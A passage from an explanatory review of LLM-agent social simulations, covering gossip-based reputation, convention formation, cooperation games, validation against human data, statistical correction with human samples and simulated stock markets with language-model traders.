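This law held only in the second attempt. In the first, each agent could hold just 20 reports, and the exponent was 0.245, so doubling the product would raise the failing size by only 19 per cent. Wu and Xiao suspect that new reports pushed out old ones. By their approximation, if reports last 10 rounds but 4 new ones arrive each round in a memory with 20 places, the effective lifetime is $1/(1/10 + 4/20)$, or 3.3 rounds. For the second attempt they removed the memory limit but also changed their definition of failure, so the comparison doesn't prove that memory was the cause. The first version is more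 relevant to language-model agents because their prompts are limited in length.

The law covers news about one individual. When every patient has a different courier, a larger town makes Ruth less likely to hear a complaint about the courier who will bring her tablets. If one firm makes all the deliveries, the number of complaints about it grows with the town, so Ruth's chance of hearing one stays about the same. A small pilot simulation could therefore represent the firm's reputation fairly well but exaggerate how quickly people find out about a single bad courier.

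### What language models do with the news

Wu and Xiao measured $\Delta$ for language-model agents one decision at a time. They prompted each model to either keep a credit or give it up so that a partner received three. The table shows the percentage of 24 decisions in which each model gave up the credit. The last two columns describe the same three complaints in a group of 1,000.

| Model | No information | One complaint about the partner | "3 participants" complained | "3 of the 1000 participants (0.3%)" complained |
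|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, reasoning on | 92 | 0 | 0 | 88 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash, reasoning off | 100 | 100 | 25 | 96 |

A complaint about someone other than the partner had little or no effect, so the models were not simply reacting to a negative tone. With reasoning on, DeepSeek never gave when the prompt reported only a count and nearly always gave when the prompt also included the percentage.

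In a larger set of tests, Wu and Xiao varied both the number of complaints and the stated population. They found no effect of population size in any of four models when the prompts gave only counts, but both models they tested with percentages responded to it. Claude Sonnet 5 never gave when 25 of 40 people had complained, but gave 96 per cent of the time when 25 of 200 had. DeepSeek's giving rose more gradually, from 4 to 33 per cent, and then to 54 per cent for 25 of 1,000. The count prompts were worded more mildly, so the table is the cleaner comparison. There, GPT-5.5 and Gemini hardly changed, so modellers cannot assume how a particular model will respond to a percentage. A modeller who changes "12 patients complained" to "0.1 per cent of patients complained" may unintentionally change how the simulation behaves as it grows.

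Language-model agents then interacted, with one programmed to misbehave. With 8 agents, gossip led to ten sanctions, some of which set off others. With 64 agents, gossip affected none of 945 decisions. The formula matched the total effect at both sizes, but at 64 agents only because both were zero. Each run also had just one wrongdoer, which makes the larger group an especially hard test, because a real town of 64 would have more wrongdoers than a group of 8.

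Absolute levels of behaviour were unstable even when the population stayed the same. With the model name unchanged, the share of uninformed agents who gave moved from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days. If a team ran its small population a few days before its large one, this drift could look like an effect of size. The direction in which agents responded to a complaint about their partner was more stable and stayed the same across model versions, so comparisons within one version are safer than absolute levels. Modellers should run the sizes they want to compare at the same time, and record the date as well as the model's name.

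### Where the audit failed

Wu and Xiao list twelve registered outcomes that failed, were inconclusive or relied on an inadequate test, including the first version of the gossip law. They also predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would respond to three complaints the same way whether the stated population was 8 or 1,000, but the results met none of the four criteria. An early gossip design had the opposite effect from the one they expected. Two forecasts for whole runs with language-model agents failed because of the last round, when agents knew that no later partner could punish them.

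Some full games were unusable because agents gave almost unanimously in every round but the last. Twelve versions of the prompt, including some with changed payoffs, made no difference. Gossip about misbehaviour cannot have an effect when nobody misbehaves. The residents of Smallville were also excessively polite, and a large simulation of such agents could appear to show that a town needs no enforcement.

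The audit did better on programs written by others. For a public library of cooperation games, it predicted that the payoff advantage of cooperating would turn negative between 20 and 40 players, because a fixed number of moves had to be divided among more opponents. All twenty predicted values were exactly right. The games involve no chance, so this confirms the reasoning but is little evidence about messier systems. In a published model with limited memory, the audit predicted the right kind of collapse but at a population two to two and a half times too small. The researchers logged their own predictions, without independent registration, and used AI programs as auditors. The method is accurate enough to help choose which population sizes to test, but not to replace the tests.

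### Conventions and consensus

Many experiments on group size use the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose a word and score points if their words match. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave language-model agents a choice of ten letters and a memory of five encounters. With three of the four models, groups of 24 settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of 200 took about the same number of rounds.

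Size matters much more for what the group agrees on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had groups of agents settle on one word from a pair. For one pair, the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63 to 72, 98 and finally 100 per cent as the group grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The researchers kept the computation for large groups manageable by storing each model's choice probabilities in advance and drawing from them.

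*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes GPT-4o agents that had to agree on "Dog" or "Cat". The winner varied between runs with 8 agents and was always "Cat" with 800. Tanaka explains that one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next, so a few chance choices can decide the outcome in a group of 8. In a group of 800 they mostly cancel out, but a slight preference shared by every agent doesn't.

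With enough agents, a small bias in the language model toward one candidate could therefore make all hundred of Park's simulated elections produce the same winner, and that agreement would look like certainty about the voters.

Agreement can also arise with very little influence between agents. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid, where each answered yes or no after seeing its four neighbours' answers, and separated the neighbours' influence from the model's own preference. From his estimates for Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness setting, we calculate that an agent would give its preferred answer about 94 per cent of the time even if all four neighbours disagreed. All three models he tested were small, but separating the two effects is a useful check before interpreting a simulated consensus as persuasion.

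#### A limit on group size that depends on the prompt

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent a list of everyone's current opinion on an arbitrary choice between two options. The chance that an agent picked the first option followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

where $m$ is the first option's share minus the second's, and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority. Suppose a group is split 60 to 40, so $m$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 3$, the next agent joins the majority 77 per cent of the time, and the majority grows. With $\beta = 1$ the figure is 60 per cent, which only reproduces the existing split.

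The pull weakened in most models as the list grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. De Marzo and colleagues found no limit up to 1,000 agents for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared these group sizes with the 150 to 300 people in typical human groups.

That comparison now looks doubtful. Itkin (2026) repeated the test in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* and found that the limit comes from how agents take in a long list of opinions. When he added the totals for each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's limit disappeared. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, had no limit even without the totals. His estimate for GPT-4o with the plain list was about 900, far above the earlier 80, so the size of the limit depends heavily on the method. A modeller could create or remove the limit by choosing whether agents see a list or a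 tally, and neither choice would show how many real people can agree.

#### Stubborn minorities and slow agreement

Findings on the influence of stubborn minorities also differ. Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced agents who always used a rival word into groups that had already agreed on one. Converting the rest took between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and the word. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), stubborn agents making up 10 per cent of the population barely moved the average opinion. Their main effect was to reduce the share of runs that reached consensus, from 100 per cent to zero for a Llama model and from 91 to 70 per cent for a Qwen model. The tasks differ, but both results vary enough between models that a simulated campaign by a few angry patients should be run on several models.

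Larger groups may also need more time. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents inventing names for objects reached consensus at every group size tested, but larger groups took longer. The slowest case, with 20 agents and 10 objects, needed about 4,572 rounds, so a modeller who stopped after 1,000 would have recorded a failure. Giving each agent enough interactions can largely remove the problem, as *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) found with small trained networks instead of language models. With an average of 100,000 interactions per agent, communication succeeded 99 per cent of the time among 10 agents and 96 per cent among 1,000. The larger group needed 50 million interactions in total, a hundred times as many as the smaller one.

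### Cooperation

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which each player gains by taking more or giving less, but everyone suffers if all do so. The paper is concerned with AI assistants acting for users, but social scientists use the same games to study people. Three language models wrote strategies as code, some with instructions to be selfish and others to serve the group. A population of 512 players then played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy whoever earned more. The table shows how much of the possible collective benefit the players finally achieved.

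| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Much of this comes from the arithmetic of the games. In the first, the program doubles each unit paid in and shares it equally among the group. A player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of 4 but only 3 per cent in a group of 64, and so loses almost twice as much in the larger group. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than other groups and attract imitators. If half the population cooperates, about 6 per cent of random groups of 4 will contain only cooperators, but almost no groups of 64 will.

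This experiment kept the population at 512 and changed only the size of the groups. Enlarging the population can have the opposite effect. In a similar game about preventing a disaster, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found that imitation favoured the smallest contributor when the population was a single table of players. In a larger population that mixed between tables, imitation favoured the player who contributed exactly a fair share, as long as the risk of disaster was moderate or high. This is probably because the smallest contributor at a single table always does better than the others, while in a larger population the tables that fail to prevent the disaster do worse than those that succeed. A modeller therefore has to decide separately how many agents to include, how many each one deals with, and whose success each one can see.

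## Testing a simulation against real people

Before the pharmacy chain acts on what its simulated patients do, it needs to compare them with real ones. The table lists five ways to do this, from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Test | What the chain compares | Why passing is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answers | Answers from Ruth's agent and from Ruth | If 70 patients in 100 prefer the counter and every agent does too, 70 agents are right but none chooses delivery |
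| A group's spread | The split among the agents and in a survey | The split can be right at today's fee and wrong at any other |
| The effect of a treatment | The change among the agents and in a randomised trial | Agents can react correctly to a fee and far too strongly to a neighbour's story |
| A pattern produced by interaction | The spread of a rumour or habit among the agents and in a real town | The modeller may have adjusted the simulation to fit that town, or the case may be in the language model's training data |
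| A new event | A forecast recorded in advance and the outcome | A single success can be luck |

Agents can fail an easier test and still pass a harder one, because their errors about individuals can cancel out and leave the group's split right. Results on the first two tests are moderate so far. Stanford's interview agents gave the same answer as the person they were modelled on about 69 per cent of the time, and the best model that Hu and colleagues tested closed about 40 per cent of the gap between an even split and the group's real split.

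*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. It uses a climate change experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions, such as telling people about the scientific consensus. Three small language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policy and actions. Their typical error for one person was 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 23 to 24 of ordinary regressions. But their error for the average effect of an intervention was about 9 points, twice that of the regressions. The models' effect estimates were hardly better in countries where their answers were more realistic (a rank correlation of 0.10).

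Li and Ji then chose a prompt using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a company without a trial would have to. The prompt that gave the most realistic answers included examples from similar respondents, but it made the estimated intervention effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

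One cause is that the models tie behaviour too closely to opinion. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 among the agents Li and Ji built with GPT-4o-mini. A message that convinced Ruth's agent that delivery is sensible would probably also make it sign up, while Ruth might agree and keep queuing. Newer models may make smaller errors, and the regressions had the advantage of learning from human data. But a company that checks only how realistic the answers are wouldn't notice either problem.

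### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known test of treatment effects is more encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as many different Americans, some shown the treatment and some not, and took the difference between the two groups' average answers as the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and people who forecast the same results did no better.

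Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online before the training data ended. The correlation was still high. The model could not have been simply recalling those results, but it could have learned from similar experiments. Learning from similar experiments is a legitimate way to forecast, but it helps less with a treatment unlike any that social scientists have tried.

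The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports that the model overestimated the size of effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that it exaggerated them by about a factor of two, so a trial planned on such a prediction would have too few participants. Correlations between predicted and measured effects were also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once, though they were similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes that correlations in the original study were also low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. GPT-4 could often predict which message worked better overall, but not which groups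 it worked better for.

Other tests have found a similar pattern. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where an effect depends on another condition. For example, free delivery might raise uptake only where queues are long. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with worse results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

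*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that discuss a decision. In the human experiments, people made foreign-policy choices alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. GPT-4o agents given the participants' profiles got the result right in all three experiments on individuals, and matched the direction of the human effects in five of six comparisons between groups.

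This is weaker evidence about interaction than it seems. Discussion made no significant difference to the biases in the human experiments, so agents that reacted correctly as individuals would also have got most of the group results right. The human study also appeared in 2022, two years before GPT-4o, so its results may have been in the model's training data.

### Patterns produced by interaction

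Researchers have done much less to test whether interacting agents produce the patterns that interacting people do. Larooij and Törnberg sorted 35 papers on such simulations by their main methods of validation, and some papers had more than one. In 14 papers, researchers looked for a familiar social pattern without measuring how closely the simulation matched it. In 12, people or language models judged whether the behaviour was realistic, and in 12, researchers compared it with data from people. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous papers didn't show that their simulations were accurate enough for their purpose.

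A simulation can reproduce a human pattern without matching its strength. In OASIS, the simulation of X and Reddit, agents tended to follow the first like or dislike that a comment received, as people do, but more strongly. A company that used such agents to study reviews would overestimate how much damage an early complaint does.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) is a larger review, expanded in September 2026 to cover 576 studies from 350 papers. The name comes from six requirements that the researchers think a simulation of collective behaviour should meet.

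| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking | 85.4 |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other, not to totals that the researcher supplies | 92.6 |
| Memory | Agents keep what they learn and update it | 83.5 |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't instruct agents to show the behaviour under study | 46.7 |
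| Unawareness | The language model can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7 |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people, not only with a theory | 36.1 |

Only 14 studies met all six requirements, and 91.1 per cent broke at least one. The percentages in the table leave out studies that gave too little information to judge.

The researchers measured unawareness by giving six leading models the instructions from each study and asking them to guess its purpose. The models were right 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in a pilot with 39 papers. The two sets of studies differ, but better models will probably recognise more experiments, which makes them worse stand-ins for people who have never heard of the theory. Human participants have the same problem to a lesser degree. Economics students, for example, are more likely than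 others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in some games.

The researchers also used language models to judge whether the instructions steered the agents. The models' judgements agreed only moderately with those of human checkers and often flagged harmless descriptions of personality, so the figure for minimal control is rough.

The team then repeated five published simulations and changed the designs to meet the principles.

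| Published effect | Problem in the original design | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| False news convinces many agents | The prompt told agents to favour information that fitted their beliefs | Believers fell from 56 to 33 per cent |
| Friendships become balanced, so that an enemy's enemy is a friend | Agents saw a list of who was friends with whom | Balanced groups of three fell from 61 to 34 per cent |
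| Agents pass a message along a chain accurately | The prompt told them to be as accurate as possible | The message changed about as fast as when the prompt told them to be inaccurate |
| Agents follow the majority | One agent read how many others had chosen each answer | Agents changed their answers less often after a real discussion |
| A few agents gain most of the friends | Agents saw how many friends everyone had | The distribution of friends stayed about the same |

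In the false-news and message experiments, the original prompts asked for the behaviour that the studies then reported, so those results mostly measured how well the model follows instructions. When the researchers tested the changes separately in the friendship experiment, interaction alone made almost no difference, but hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points. With the original prompts, agents often referred to social balance theory in their reasoning.

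Four of the five results therefore depended on the design, but the comparisons don't show which design is closer to human behaviour. People do follow majorities and believe news that suits them, so a simulation whose agents do less of either isn't necessarily more realistic. Finding out which design is closer requires data from people, which almost two-thirds of the studies didn't have.

### The micro-to-macro validity gap

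Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, explain how a society of agents can look plausible and still be wrong. A fault in the language model shapes how each agent behaves, the agents pass its effects to each other, and the overall result is distorted. In the pharmacy case, the fault might be the model's tendency to agree. Ruth's agent and her neighbours' agents would then accept any advice about delivery, and the whole simulated town would switch within a month, though every conversation could be believable.

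Some faults grow as the agents interact, so that repeated runs give very different results and the modeller notices the problem. Others pull all the agents towards the model's usual opinion, so that repeated runs agree on the same wrong result. Taillandier and colleagues propose measuring this loss of variety with

$$\text{DHI}(t) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_0)}$$

where $X_t$ is the agents' opinions at step $t$ and $\mathrm{Var}$ is their variance. If the standard deviation of opinions on delivery falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the index is $1 - 0.25/2.25$, or 0.89. Real opinions also converge sometimes, so the number is useful only beside the same measurement on people.

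The paper also proposes a test of whether the conversations matter. The modeller replaces the language-model agents with simple ones that never talk and choose at random, with the same frequencies as the originals. If the town ends up in the same state, the conversations don't help explain the result, and the modeller could have saved the cost of running them. The paper doesn't apply either measure to a real simulation, so nobody yet knows how many published results would pass.

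Taillandier and colleagues favour hybrid simulations, but warn that a rigorous environment can make untested agents seem more credible than they are. Correct accounts and delivery routes in the simulation are not evidence that an agent decides as the person it represents would.

### New events and commercial systems

A forecast of a future event is the cleanest test, because the outcome cannot have influenced the modeller's choices or appeared in the language model's training data. Commercial systems have faced few such tests in public. Aaru, a start-up valued at nearly $1 billion, builds simulated populations from public and licensed data. *AI开始预测人类* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Aaru got the 2024 US election wrong, but that it reproduced a complex survey for the consultancy EY in one day and closely matched the original results. The article gives no figures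 for either case.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. In the EY project, Aaru had to match the answers to a survey that people had already taken, which tests whether it can reproduce the spread of answers in a group. The election also depended on who would turn out to vote and on events late in the campaign. One miss is weak evidence against Aaru, as one correct call would have been in its favour. A system that calls 70 per cent of yes-or-no events correctly would need a record of about 25 independent events for its lead over coin-flipping to reach two standard errors. A company could build such a record by publishing every forecast in advance.

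Other commercial figures often come from easier tests. Huxiu reports that the agents in MatrAIx, the project with 8.3 billion personas, followed their assigned persona in 91.5 per cent of 400 controlled experiments. An agent could follow its persona perfectly without resembling any real person. Simile's 85 per cent comes from a published academic study, not from a public test of the models it sells. Huxiu notes that the industry still has no common standard of accuracy, so customers can't compare one company's figure with another's.

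### Rough simulations as pilot studies

Many researchers think simulations are already good enough for some purposes. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* reports that Anthis, the lead author of *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, is optimistic because fairly crude methods have produced promising results. He expects another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Bickley recommends using simulations to supplement pilot studies, and Zhu and colleagues would use them to choose which treatments to test on people.

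The argument for using a simulation is strongest when the alternative is also poor. Suppose the chain has ten versions of a letter about home delivery and can properly test only three. A pilot with 50 patients per letter would measure the difference between two letters with a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably rank letters whose effects differ by 5 points. A simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on that. If it ranks a bad letter first, the chain will find out in the trial, before sending the letter to everyone.

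If the simulation ranks a good letter last, the trial can't correct the mistake, because no patient receives that letter. The chain could guard against this by adding a randomly chosen low-ranked letter to the trial. Choosing among ten similar letters is more like a megastudy than the 70 separate experiments, so the lower correlations from megastudies are the relevant ones. Bickley points out that combining the model's forecasts with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, and the chain's pharmacists could supply human forecasts.

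Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory uses of this kind if the results survive different random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of language model. They reject precise forecasts from language models without explicit rules to constrain them. Ranking also carries a risk, because it works for harmful messages too. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such messages may still help someone choose the most effective ones.

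### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

If the chain needs a number and not just a ranking, it can ask a small sample of real patients and use their answers to correct the simulation's estimate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the chain has digital twins of 10,000 patients, and 60 per cent of them would accept home delivery. It then asks 400 of the patients directly, and 52 per cent say yes, compared with 58 per cent of their twins. The twins overstate acceptance by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is $60 - 6$, or 54 per cent.

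The correction removes the twins' average bias, however large, provided that the 400 are a random sample of the same patients. But it also adds noise. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d - b^2}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the share of the 400 whose twin gives a different answer, $b$ is the average gap between twins and people (0.06), $n$ is 400, $p$ is the twins' share of yes answers (0.60) and $N$ is 10,000. If twins and people disagree on 30 per cent of answers, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. Asking the 400 people and ignoring the twins gives 2.5, so the twins have made the estimate worse. At 15 per cent disagreement, the standard error falls to 2.0. The twins help only if they disagree with their people on fewer than about 24 per cent of answers.

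How well each twin matches its own person therefore matters even when the chain wants only an average. Suppose the twins had exactly the right overall split, but their individual answers were unrelated to those of the people they represent. On a question this evenly divided, they would disagree with those people about half the time, and the estimate would be much noisier.

A tuned version avoids this by giving the twins a weight, $\lambda$:

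$$\hat{p} = 52 + \lambda\,(60 - 58)$$

A weight of 1 gives the same correction as before, while a weight of 0 means the chain ignores the twins. The best weight depends on how well each twin tracks its own person, which the chain can estimate from the 400.

| Method | Estimate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 52.0 | 2.5 |
| Plain correction, 30% disagreement | 54.0 | 2.8 |
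| Tuned correction, 30% disagreement, weight 0.39 | 52.8 | 2.3 |
| Plain correction, 15% disagreement | 54.0 | 2.0 |
| Tuned correction, 15% disagreement, weight 0.68 | 53.4 | 1.8 |

At 30 per cent disagreement, the tuned estimate is as precise as interviewing about 470 people, so the 10,000 twins are worth about 70 extra interviews. At 15 per cent, they are worth about 360. Whether that justifies building them depends on what an interview costs and how many questions the chain can ask the same twins.

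Researchers can correct treatment effects in a similar way. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several such methods make an experiment more precise, including one that tunes the weight separately for each group in the trial. The paper also provides software that helps divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. When Zhu and colleagues tried the approach on human samples that overrepresented certain groups, adding the simulated answers only sometimes improved the estimate.

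All these corrections require comparing the simulated answers with those of many real people. A simulated market produces a price history, and there is only one real history to compare it with, so a modeller can't remove its bias by sampling 400 real markets.

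## Simulated markets with language-model traders

A simulated market needs traders who send orders and a rule that turns the orders into prices. Most large stock exchanges use a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and many simulators do the same.

### Matching five orders

Each order gives a number of shares and the worst price its sender will accept. The exchange fills the best-priced offer first. When several offers have the same price, it fills the earliest first.

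| Order | What the exchange does | Highest offer to buy | Lowest offer to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells 100 at $10.20 or more | Adds it to the book | None | $10.20 |
| B sells 50 at $10.10 or more | Adds it to the book | None | $10.10 |
| C buys 80 at $10.00 or less | Adds it to the book | $10.00 | $10.10 |
| D sells 50 at $10.10 or more | Adds it to the book behind B | $10.00 | $10.10 |
| E buys 70 at $10.15 or less | Gives E 50 shares from B and 20 from D at $10.10 | $10.00 | $10.10 |

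The share price is now $10.10, the price of the latest trade. E would have paid $10.15, but a trade takes place at the price already in the book. If E had wanted 120 shares, the last 20 would have stayed in the book as an offer to buy at $10.15, and the lowest offer to sell would have been A's at $10.20. One large order would have raised both the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell without any news about the company.

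### Random traders

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of a market's success depends on its traders by replacing people with programs that made random offers. Each buyer had a private value for the goods and each seller a private cost. The programs had no memory or strategy, but a budget limit stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking less than their cost. These markets achieved nearly 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade on average, about as much as markets of human traders. Without the budget limit, they achieved a much smaller share of the gains.

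The limit works because it tends to direct goods to the buyers who value them most, although no trader intends this. If someone offers to sell at $1.50, a buyer who values the good at $3 and bids at random between zero and $3 will accept half the time, while a buyer who values it at $1 never can. An efficient simulated market is no evidence that its traders think like people, because the market's rules may have produced most of the efficiency.

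Language models can do worse than random traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' values and sellers' costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25. At the equilibrium price of $2.00, six trades produce $7.50 in total gains. In each of five rounds, the program gave randomly chosen agents up to 300 turns to make an offer. The researchers ran each market ten times.

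| Traders | Share of possible gains, range over five rounds (%) | Price dispersion, first round | Price dispersion, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human subjects (1962) | Not given | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79 to 91 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 to 83 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 to 67 | 20.1 | 15.6 |

Price dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. People's prices moved steadily toward $2.00, and only the smallest model showed the same pattern. An earlier replication, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), also found that prices fluctuated around $2.00 without settling.

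The GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close. Closing a $1 gap this way takes 100 turns, a third of the round, and many profitable trades never happened. Random traders often close the gap by chance. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more trades, and their design wasn't meant to isolate the effect of model size. Gode and Sunder also used different values and costs, so the efficiency figures aren't strictly comparable. But the example shows that a shared habit of holding out for the last cent can prevent profitable trades in a market whose rules work well with traders who have no strategy.

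### Stylised facts

Real share prices can't be compared with a known equilibrium, so modellers usually check whether a simulation has the stylised facts of real markets. One is fat tails, which means that extreme returns are more common than in a bell curve. The usual measure is the kurtosis,

$$\kappa = \frac{E[(r_t-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $r_t$ is the return in period $t$, $\mu$ the average return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a share moves 1 per cent up or down on 98 days, and 10 per cent on two days, in equal numbers each way, the kurtosis is about 23.

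Markets also show clustered volatility, in which large moves tend to follow large moves in either direction. Returns are almost uncorrelated from one period to the next, but their absolute sizes are positively correlated. Trading volume also tends to be higher when prices move a lot, and volatility tends to rise more after a fall than after a rise of the same size.

Simple rule-based models reproduce many of these facts. The Santa Fe market produced clustered volatility in the 1990s, and Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, cite a 1999 model by Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi that produced both fat tails and clustered volatility. Its traders only followed trends or bought on fundamental value, the worth of a share judged by the company's earnings and assets. Finding the same features in a market of language-model traders therefore doesn't show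 that the language model produced them.

In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 traders, first with no language model and then with up to five language-model traders. The simulation passed all their checks every time, including with no language model.

| Statistic, from one-minute prices | 18 real Japanese stocks | Simulation with no language model |
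|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 7.85 | 5.11 |
| Correlation of absolute returns, one minute apart | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Five minutes apart | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Ten minutes apart | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of absolute return and volume | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The checks required only that each number be positive. In real markets, a burst of volatility was still clearly visible after ten minutes, but in the simulation it had almost vanished after five. The simulated market would have failed a test of how close its numbers were to the real ones, and such a test would be more useful for estimating the risk of a crash.

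### How much the language model decides

Simulators differ in how much of each trade they leave to the language model. In StockAgent and TwinMarket, the model makes the whole decision for every trader. Cao and colleagues built versions of both for a simulated Chinese stock market, where the TwinMarket prompt differs mainly in also asking for a belief about the market and an intention before the order. The original TwinMarket also included a social network. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a survey, reports that it produced fat tails, clustered volatility, booms and crashes. The survey also describes rumours that spread through the network and shift the mood of the market, an effect that simple trading rules leave out. But a simulated crash is not enough to show that rumours spread or move prices as they do among real investors.

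Hashimoto and colleagues gave the language model a smaller job in their FCLAgent. It sees a trader's cash, shares, past trades and paper profit, together with the highest and lowest prices so far, and chooses only whether to buy or sell. The number of shares is fixed, and a traditional formula sets the price by first predicting the return per step:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{w_f+w_c+w_n}\left(\frac{w_f}{\tau_f}\ln\frac{p^f}{p_t}+\frac{w_c}{\tau}\ln\frac{p_t}{p_{t-\tau}}+w_n\epsilon\right)$$

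Here $p_t$ is the current price, $p^f$ the fundamental value and $\epsilon$ random noise. The first term predicts a return to fundamental value over $\tau_f$ steps, and the second predicts that the trend of the last $\tau$ steps will continue. The weights $w_f$, $w_c$ and $w_n$ differ between traders.

Suppose a share trades at $300, its fundamental value is $306 and it traded at $297 a hundred steps ago. With weights of 10, 1.5 and 1, $\tau_f = 200$, $\tau = 100$ and no noise, the formula predicts a price of $302.75 after a hundred steps. If the language model chooses to buy and the trader's margin is 0.5 per cent, the trader bids $301.24, or the lowest offer to sell if that is cheaper. If the model chooses to sell, the trader asks for $304.26, and the order probably waits. Because the language model doesn't calculate the price, it can't make an arithmetical mistake in it, and a rash choice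 has a limited effect.

Hashimoto and colleagues used this design to study a pattern in real markets, where shares close to their all-time high tend to do worse afterwards. The coefficient for ten-day returns was −0.73 in the real data, on the paper's scale, and −0.01 in the simulation without language-model traders. With one to five of them among the 1,000 traders, it ranged from −0.32 to −1.31. This result is more interesting than the stylised facts because the rules alone didn't produce it. But it is uncertain because each setting had only five runs, and in the setting that gave −1.31, the standard deviation between runs was 1.90. The researchers also had the language-model traders place larger orders than most others to amplify their influence.

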